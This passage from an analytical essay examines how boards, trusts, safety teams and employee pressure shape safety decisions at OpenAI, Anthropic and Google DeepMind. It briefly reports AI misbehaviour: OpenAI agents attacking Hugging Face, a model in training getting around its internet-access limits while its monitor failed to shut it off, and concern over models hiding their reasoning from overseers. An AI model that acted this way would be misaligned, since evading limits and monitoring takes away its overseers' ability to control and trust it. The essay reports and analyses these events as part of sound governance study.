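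The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, write that concerns over AI safety were offered as a rationale, but the board's announcement mentioned only candor. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. Even so, a board that ordered its company to stop training a dangerous model would need the same people to obey.

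### DeepMind's conditions and its bid for autonomy

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly got Google to promise that it would set up an ethics and safety board and would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Google never published the names of the board's members, and the board reportedly met only once.

The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. At one point they sought a legal structure like those nonprofits use, arguing that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting the founders more independence. The 2023 merger that formed Google DeepMind bound DeepMind more tightly to its parent company.

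DeepMind had the most bargaining power before its sale to Google, when it could still refuse. Afterward Google owned the shares, covered the losses and paid for the computers. A promise made in a sale is hard to enforce if the only people with an interest in enforcing it now work for the buyer. As far as outsiders could see, DeepMind's ethics board had no power comparable to the OpenAI directors' legal power to dismiss the chief executive.

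### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders tried to build the check into the company's ownership. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public interest against profit. But shareholders normally choose such a company's directors, so the directors still have reason to please them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the remedy, a trust whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds special Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Its share of the board was to grow to a majority within four years.

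The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic on the trust's design, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust exists to serve the same purpose as the company, not to benefit particular people. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, though Anthropic's board chose the original five. Of those five, only Christiano was known mainly for alignment research. The others ran a policy institute or worked in global health and charity.

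The trust does not manage the company, and none of its published powers lets it veto the training or release of a model. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust also cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly and would have to elect directors willing to do so.

Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors became a majority of its board when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. By October 2026 they had lost that majority because one of the trust's four seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, breaking ties. If the six had split along those lines, his side would have won. The trust could restore its majority by filling the seat.

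Anthropic changed its voting structure when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. NDTV Profit and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describe five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and other shareholders | One vote per share on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters |
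| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Generally nothing |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors |

When Anthropic listed, the trust could elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders choose the other three through their share. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven founders directs that share, so four of them could outvote Amodei.

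This strongly protects Anthropic from outside investors. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they get Class N shares. No group of investors could vote out directors for being too cautious.

The protection against Anthropic's own leaders is weaker. The 2023 design already let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's corporate structure* found no such override in the company's charter before the listing and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic's employees could do so by voting with the founders, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave to defeat their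 board.

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its recent appointments support this view. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had become a trustee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. People like these may be quite capable of challenging a chief executive, but they would probably depend on Anthropic's own researchers to tell them when a model was dangerous.

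The trust is not publicly known to have used its power against management. Holding back a new model for a year would be a serious test, because Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. Much of that would be due even without a new model to sell. But Anthropic had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale brought in another $81 billion. It could therefore probably afford a year's delay if its founders and staff accepted the decision.

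## Safety teams and the resources they were promised

Most safety researchers have no vote on a board. They report to managers who set their budget, approve their hires, choose launch dates and decide what they may publish. A safety team can usually choose its own experiments and report its findings to colleagues, but it can only advise on most other matters.

Executives can put a release deadline ahead of safety advice. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Altman from twenty House Democrats, who cited New York Times reporting. According to that reporting, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

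A formal launch review gives safety staff more power, but they can hold up a launch only if executives submit it for review. By 2023 OpenAI had a Deployment Safety Board to review releases. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarizes an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. According to the article, Altman seemed to be trying to bypass safety processes to move faster shortly before his dismissal. The directors had also found that he had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the board's review procedures.

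### The Superalignment promise

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, with Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge. The team had four years to find ways to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

The words "to date" made the promise smaller than many people thought. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, for example, described it as 20 percent of the company's total compute. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and doubled its supply every year. By July 2027 it would have 1,600 units, and the promised 20 would be 1.25 percent of them. OpenAI also published no schedule, so it could have given the team very little at first and still claimed to be keeping the promise.

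Even so, the team seems to have received less than it expected. Leike resigned in May 2024 and said his team had been "struggling for compute". Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*, citing CNBC, adds that he had found it harder and harder to get the research done. Fortune later reported that the team never got its 20 percent.

Besides his complaint about computers, Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for some time about the company's priorities. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his charge that products had come before safety. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier, left the same week without a similar public complaint.

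OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved some of its members to other groups. The company described this as integrating the team more deeply into its research. A safety researcher who works alongside the people training a model may have more effect than one in a separate department. But the change also left nobody responsible for requesting the rest of the promised 20 percent.

Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left OpenAI. They included Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who said he had given up equity to be free to criticize the company, and two Superalignment researchers whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking. One of the two, Leopold Aschenbrenner, disputed the charge. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document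 with three outside researchers.

Ten people, excluding administrative and communications staff, contributed to a December 2023 announcement of Superalignment research grants. By mid-May 2024, only three of them still worked at OpenAI. In August, Fortune (2024) listed one of the three, Collin Burns, among further departures, along with OpenAI co-founder John Schulman.

The shortage of compute probably doesn't explain all of these exits, because people on the losing side of a fight over who runs a company often leave regardless of their budgets. Many of the exits followed the failed attempt to remove Altman, and Transformer noted that Leike, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner did not appear to have signed the staff letter demanding his return.

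The team did produce research before it closed. Delaney and colleagues credit the team with using GPT-4 to write plain-language explanations of what single neurons do in GPT-2, a much older model. Its researchers also had a weak model supervise a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI they cannot fully understand.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI also disbanded two smaller teams. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, led the AGI readiness team, which advised the company on how well it and the world were preparing for AGI. He left in October 2024, and OpenAI split his team among other groups. In September 2024, the company had made Joshua Achiam head of mission alignment, to keep its work tied to its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. OpenAI disbanded his team in February 2026 and gave him the title of chief futurist.

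These closures are weaker evidence of neglect than the end of Superalignment. OpenAI had not publicly promised either team a share of its computing power, and it reassigned the staff who stayed. A small advisory group is also easy to break up, since doing so delays no products. Each time, OpenAI lost a group whose main job was to ask whether the company was ready, under a leader senior enough to raise that question with executives.

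### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can read it for signs of misbehavior. All three researchers had been trying to protect this safety tool. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak had led a paper urging companies to preserve it. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

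Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what followed. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Balesni and some colleagues drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning from people. He said he discussed it with an OpenAI board member and a senior executive. He also said OpenAI had authorized him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

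Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack. He argued inside the company that METR needed more access. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry.

On September 1 the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's latest model, used a technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation, and Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the private messaging app Signal. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

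Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the reply that OpenAI's research leaders posted on October 9. The leaders wrote that the three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the firings were related to safety concerns and declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private.

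The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside and never received a written explanation. The reasons they heard in person differed:

- Korbak said OpenAI objected to the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes.
- Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations.
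- Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, had opened one sensitive message by mistake, and had reported it at once.

Korbak believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a post in which Balesni attributed the firings to the researchers' choice to put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

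OpenAI had an ordinary business reason to investigate, because a news site had just published what looked like details of its most valuable model. Greenblatt denies being the source. But OpenAI has said that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals and that Wang's access to the email was not itself a problem, so the decisive reason remains undisclosed. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thought the reasons the three were given looked like pretexts, but nobody outside OpenAI can check that without knowing what the alleged breach was.

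The dismissals could make other staff more cautious even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes a letter in which the three asked OpenAI to keep the ability to monitor its models and not to use their case as an excuse to drop outside auditors.

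In September, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for outside evaluators. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these agreements fall well short of the pledge. They are short pilots, the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three former employees also saw the terms as a retreat from the pledge.

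OpenAI also kept some control over what the assessors publish. Apollo may report unfavorable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Apollo cannot publish anything it learns only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader, but it also lets Anthropic's staff withhold model designs, which were the subject of OpenAI's leak investigation.

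### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI the same week, after three and a half years there, and explained why in The Atlantic. According to the Indian Express article *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

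Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens its safeguards in response. He argued that this more or less guarantees some failures, which grow more serious as the models become more capable. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* recounts one of his examples. OpenAI improved its security after the Hugging Face attack, but a model in training later got around limits on its internet access. A monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model off automatically.

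He wanted AI companies to borrow more from fields such as nuclear power, which use several layers of protection to keep one mistake from causing a disaster. He also wanted new science to establish that a model will behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable systems. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that the company also pointed to its work with outside evaluators and its improved monitoring.

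Robinson had more influence over OpenAI's written rules than almost any outsider has, and he still concluded that the company was not careful enough. He blamed its culture, so his essay is stronger evidence of how a senior insider saw the company than of who decided any particular launch. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, had made a vaguer complaint when he left. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes him on how hard it was to "truly let our values govern our actions", though he did not say exactly why he was leaving.

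### What companies have adopted

Safety teams have had more success getting their methods used. RLHF is now a standard part of training chatbots. Anthropic's researchers developed a variant called constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles, reducing the need for human judges. Delaney and colleagues consider such methods reasonably effective at stopping chatbots from giving offensive replies.

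Safety staff also test models before launch, checking, for example, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or copy itself to another computer to escape control. The safety frameworks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind connect these results to safeguards. The European Union's AI Act now requires evaluations of general-purpose models, so testing is no longer entirely voluntary.

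A company's own tests can still be too easy. Delaney and colleagues point out that a developer has reason to design evaluations its models will pass, and that outside testers may be lenient with a client that could hire someone else. Even rigorous test results only inform the decision whether to launch a model.

OpenAI's researchers also read its models' chains of thought to work out how hundreds of its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In October OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is an easier test than a live attack because the developers already know what went wrong. But the result suggests that the better monitoring the two employees had requested months before the breach was technically possible.

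Most of these methods also serve the companies commercially, so they might have adopted much of this with less prompting from safety staff.

### Which safety research companies publish

Delaney and colleagues compared what companies published with what they had an incentive to study. The researchers searched the three companies' websites and a public server for research papers. They included a paper if a company listed it on its site or if the first author worked there, and put each one in the category that fitted best. They corrected their results in September 2024, after finding that a fault in their code had left out relevant papers. The table gives the corrected counts and summarizes their reasoning about incentives.

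| Research area | Papers | What a company stands to gain or lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback | 31 | Much more helpful products, fewer offensive replies |
| Interpretability | 19 | Appeals to technical recruits and may improve models, but could invite regulation |
| Robustness against unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | Customers can use models for higher-stakes work |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence of safety for regulators and the public |
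| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | Limits on it may make AI agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | More reliable products |
| Safety by design, meaning new kinds of AI with stronger guarantees | 2 | Distant payoff, little help to current products |
| Unlearning, or removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | Helps with privacy law, but adds little to the product |
| Model organisms | 1 | Alarming publicity and possible legal liability |
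| Safety when AI systems interact | 0 | Useful for AI agents, but blame for failures is hard to assign |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | Little publicity value, though it may let a company use models it does not fully trust |

The top four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers, or 86 percent, though paper counts are a rough guide to effort because a paper may take a week or a year. Companies have a fairly clear business reason to pursue at least three of these four areas. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, safety by design, and interactions between AI systems unless governments, charities or universities paid for the work.

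Interpretability research is harder to explain by profit alone. Anthropic produced most of the papers, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind stood to benefit similarly. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain the difference. Anthropic's researchers also pioneered model organisms, an area Delaney and colleagues consider commercially unattractive. Both areas are probably better evidence of influence by safety-minded staff and founders than the popularity of RLHF, because a company interested only in profit would have had less reason to work on them.

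The study also predicted that companies would take up AI control if outsiders showed it was promising. That seems to be happening. OpenAI has run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood came in to assess its safety systems. Apollo's new project will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would catch them.

### Google DeepMind's quieter record

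Safety work at Google DeepMind has caused less public conflict. The company published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. It has also published several papers on unlearning, and more than a thousand teams entered its competition for new unlearning methods. Privacy law gives Google a reason to care about unlearning, but this research does little to make a model more capable.

The mapping study understates Google DeepMind's work on interactions between AI systems. DeepMind researchers built Melting Pot, a set of simulated situations for testing whether AI agents cooperate, and the company has a team on game theory and multi-agent systems. The study counted none of this work, in some cases because a paper's first author worked elsewhere or its title lacked the right words. The team does not describe its work as safety research, so someone counting safety staff could easily miss it too.

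It is harder to tell whether Google DeepMind's safety researchers get the resources they ask for. Google made no public promise like OpenAI's 20 percent pledge in 2023, so a researcher who left over a shortage of computing power would have had no published commitment to cite.

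## The bargaining power of staff

Staff leverage is the power employees have over a company because their quitting would harm it. Even employees with no board vote or control over budgets can have it. Capabilities researchers usually have more than safety researchers, because their departure would delay the next model more.

### How staff leverage works

In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet" if they disagreed with what a company was doing. He said each researcher had a lot of power because there were too few of them. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, explained this power using a definition from labor economics. One side has bargaining power if it can harm the other by refusing to agree, and can withstand the harm to itself. AI researchers could do both, because companies struggled to replace them and they could find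 well-paid jobs elsewhere.

A threat to leave works only if the researcher's skills are scarce. Curi, reporting for Axios in October 2026, wrote that bidding wars the year before had pushed pay packages for the most elite researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Executives also have to believe that people will leave. Belfield cited a small British survey in which 16 percent of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all tech workers. Finally, colleagues have to act together, because a company can absorb one resignation much more easily than fifty. An open letter helps by showing each signer how many others agree before anyone has to quit.

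Executives worry about future recruits as well as current staff. An OpenAI investor told Curi that the heads of AI companies must prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers.

Suppose 40 researchers want their company to drop a project worth $200 million. Executives think each of them has a 10 percent chance of quitting over a refusal, and that each departure would cost the company $100 million in lost progress. The expected loss from refusing is 40 × 0.1 × $100 million, or $400 million, so it is cheaper to give way. The same pressure can fail in three ways:

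- If the company could replace each researcher at a cost of $20 million, refusing would cost it only $80 million.
- If the staff were divided and only 15 of the 40 cared enough to consider quitting, refusing would cost $150 million.
- If the researchers asked the company to hold back a model worth $5 billion, the original $400 million would be far too little.

The last of these matters most for the pace of AGI development, because delaying a frontier model is one of the most expensive things staff could ask for.

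Staff also find it easier to block something new than to stop something already under way. Belfield compared AI researchers to "veto players", a term from political science for people who must agree to any change before it can happen. If a government and a company's managers want to start building autonomous weapons, they need researchers willing to do the work. But frontier companies are already trying to build AGI, and most of their employees joined to help.

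This leverage may not last. Belfield expected it to weaken if universities trained many more AI specialists or if the work came to require less skill. He wrote before companies could plausibly talk about automating AI research. If AI systems took over most of that research, human researchers would have much less leverage from withholding their work.

### Project Maven

The employee protest against Google's work on Project Maven is the classic case of successful staff pressure. The company was helping the US Department of Defense classify drone video. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, workers leaked information about the project to the media and signed an open letter after the reports appeared. The news broke in March 2018, and about 3,000 employees had signed by April. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set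 of AI principles. In October, it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

The demand was narrow, and Google could easily do without one contract. Belfield adds that Google depends on ordinary users, so bad publicity hurts it more than it hurts a company like Palantir, which relies on large clients. The press coverage and the staff letter therefore strengthened each other, and it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

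The employees changed what Google did, but the Pentagon could still hire another company. They also gained no lasting say in which projects Google took on. That August, news emerged that Google was secretly developing Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and staff had to organize again. Two of them anonymously called this way of restraining the company "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

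### The letter that brought back Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees used their leverage to reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman. Transformer reported that 95 percent of staff signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign. The threat was credible because the signers could follow Altman to Microsoft, and no board could have replaced nearly the whole company.

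This case counts against the hope that staff will restrain a frontier company. The leverage belonged to the entire workforce, and safety researchers were a small part of it. Their colleagues had other reasons to sign, including loyalty to Altman, equity that might lose its value, and the board's failure to explain itself. If the directors had been trying to slow OpenAI down, the staff would have defeated them just as easily.

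The few safety researchers who apparently did not sign were not united in opposition either. One of them, Jan Leike, separately called on the board to resign.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter about their right to warn the public of dangers from AI. Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The signers wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to support "a culture of open criticism". OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024) adds that they wanted the companies to be more open about possible harms and about their safety work.

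Confidentiality agreements directly weaken staff leverage, as Belfield had noted four years earlier, because they can keep people quiet even after they leave. But the signers had little leverage to end these agreements. Five were former OpenAI researchers, who could no longer threaten to quit. Several current OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared reprisals, so executives could not tell whom they risked losing. An OpenAI spokesperson made no concessions in reply, saying the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

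The letter drew attention to the problem, but the rules were still unclear more than two years later. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, the researchers asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

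### "Pacing the Frontier"

A much larger group of employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on July 28, 2026. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

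The user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list made that day, counted 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The total later reached at least 1,386. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes an early breakdown by Andrew Trask, who took the number of employees from LinkedIn:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Employees (rounded) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
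| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, guessed that the signers made up 8 to 10 percent of all frontier lab employees. Trask's figures suggest a lower share. Even if all 1,386 signers had worked at these three companies, they would have made up only about 5 percent of the staff, and some worked at Meta and elsewhere.

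The signers were unusually senior, though, and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So staff were hardly forcing executives to act. The signers addressed their request to the government, and granting it would not have required any company to delay a model that summer.

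Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity, accused the signers of "softpedaling". He objected to their statement that society "may need" the option to buy time, and to wording that treated AI as a good thing in need of some extra care. Mowshowitz agreed that the statement understated the danger, but thought its mildness made so many signatures possible. People could sign it without agreeing on how dangerous AI was or whether a slowdown was needed yet.

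The signers disagreed about this. Micah Carroll, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development in the near future. Another OpenAI signer was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight a permanent pause. If the statement had asked OpenAI to stop training its next model, these two would probably have been on opposite sides.

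The statement may still have made later pressure easier by showing worried employees how many of their colleagues felt the same way. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, became more hopeful that the world would choose to slow down, largely because of the statement.

### OpenAI's position on state bills

Staff told Curi that they had softened OpenAI's resistance to regulation. OpenAI's support for two state bills is some evidence of this. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California.

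OpenAI's spokesperson credited the company's own technology for the change but acknowledged "a lot of debate inside OpenAI". People close to the AI companies had a different explanation, telling Curi that executives were responding to a public backlash and closer scrutiny of safety incidents. They said that once some regulation seemed inevitable, it made more sense to try to shape the rules than to oppose them all.

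These explanations are compatible. A worrying lab result could alarm researchers, who then press executives already nervous about voters. All three pressures grew during the same months, so the timing of OpenAI's decisions cannot show which mattered most. The staff's account is plausible, but the staff are describing their own influence, and the company's account also makes the company look good.

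A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. Curi also reported that researchers had complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon. An executive who negotiates with a government or a rival may now have to persuade the company's own scientists to accept the result.

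### Brockman's second donation

There is better evidence that staff influenced a decision by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, not to make a political donation. He and his wife, Anna, had each given $12.5 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, according to Gizmodo. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums, and it opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". The couple had pledged another $25 million. OpenAI said they were acting in a personal capacity.

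*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported in July that seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 of their own money to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stricter safety rules.

Others complained inside the company. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on messages from OpenAI's internal Slack. According to a summary in Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), staff warned managers that the donations were damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to rivals such as Anthropic. The warning gave staff leverage because it identified both the harm to OpenAI and a competitor that would benefit.

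At the end of September Brockman told staff that he and his wife had no plans to give more "at this time". Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes his written explanation, obtained by The New York Times, that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". Brockman himself gave his colleagues' reaction as a reason, which is better evidence of staff influence than the timing of a policy change.

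Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants stricter AI rules, credited an outside campaign by progressives to make Leading the Future's money toxic, saying "the pressure is working". He may be partly right, since employees would have had less reason to worry about OpenAI's reputation if nobody outside the company had objected.

The victory also cost OpenAI nothing, because the money Brockman kept was his own. Leading the Future kept his family's original $25 million and had another $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. Three weeks after Brockman's change of plan became public, Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported that the group was spending millions to influence at least 48 congressional races.

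### Wiblin's case for public pressure

Wiblin thinks pressure on AI companies has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort behind it. He attributes this to the many people inside the companies who want to do the right thing, and to the companies' fear that staff will decide they are working for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. He therefore wants employees to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak out, and journalists and other critics to draw attention to misconduct. He expects this kind of pressure to become more important because companies may act too quickly for governments to pass laws in time.

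On this account, outside criticism works partly by changing what staff think of their employer. A company has more reason to respond to a hostile article if its own researchers find it convincing and start replying to recruiters than if only its critics read it.

One of Wiblin's examples is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing around. Under the draft, the federal government could halt a model's training only if the commerce secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a single court in Washington. The government would have to prove an imminent risk, and each order would expire after 45 days. States would lose the power to require companies to publish safety plans or report incidents.

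Critics attacked the draft online after it leaked. Amodei admitted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and in response to the criticism the company promised to rewrite the part that overrode state laws. But Wiblin says the changes covered standards for outside evaluators and rules on kill switches, and left in place the provision he considered most important, which prevented states from halting training.

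Most of the criticism Wiblin describes was public, so the example doesn't show how much of the response came from fear of losing staff. Employees also cannot bargain over a decision they do not know about. Anthropic had promoted the bill in private, which, as Wiblin points out, made it hard for insiders to object.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, which he had joined earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. In a post on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He urged researchers at the labs to "call for different conditions" instead of accepting that the race would happen anyway, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving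 AI capabilities.

He gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving after four months, because employees receive their first equity after six, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). This made it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to promote Anthropic's shares, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

Coxon's departure alone gave him little leverage over Anthropic, which could presumably replace one researcher who had been there for four months. More unusually, two team leaders who still worked there publicly supported some of his claims, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning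 superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing AI systems, wrote that employees were more concerned the more senior they were.

Neither of them endorsed everything Coxon said. Hubinger thought Anthropic was "trying its best" and that the risk from present models was low. Neither threatened to leave. But executives who might have ignored a recent hire now knew that people they relied on shared his main worry, and every potential recruit who read the posts knew it too.

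By the next day Coxon's post had more than 115 million views. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk, which grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. On September 12, Altman promised to match Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. The order of events suggests that Coxon had some influence, but the executives had other reasons to speak. Altman had told reporters in July that he and White House officials had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, and the Hugging Face attack had alarmed people throughout the industry.

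### Staying inside to sound an alarm

Some employees instead plan to stay at a frontier company until they see an imminent danger and then warn the world. This plan raises the same three doubts as a pretraining engineer's plan to speak up later: limited access to secrets, a single chance to blow the whistle, and no obvious moment to do it.

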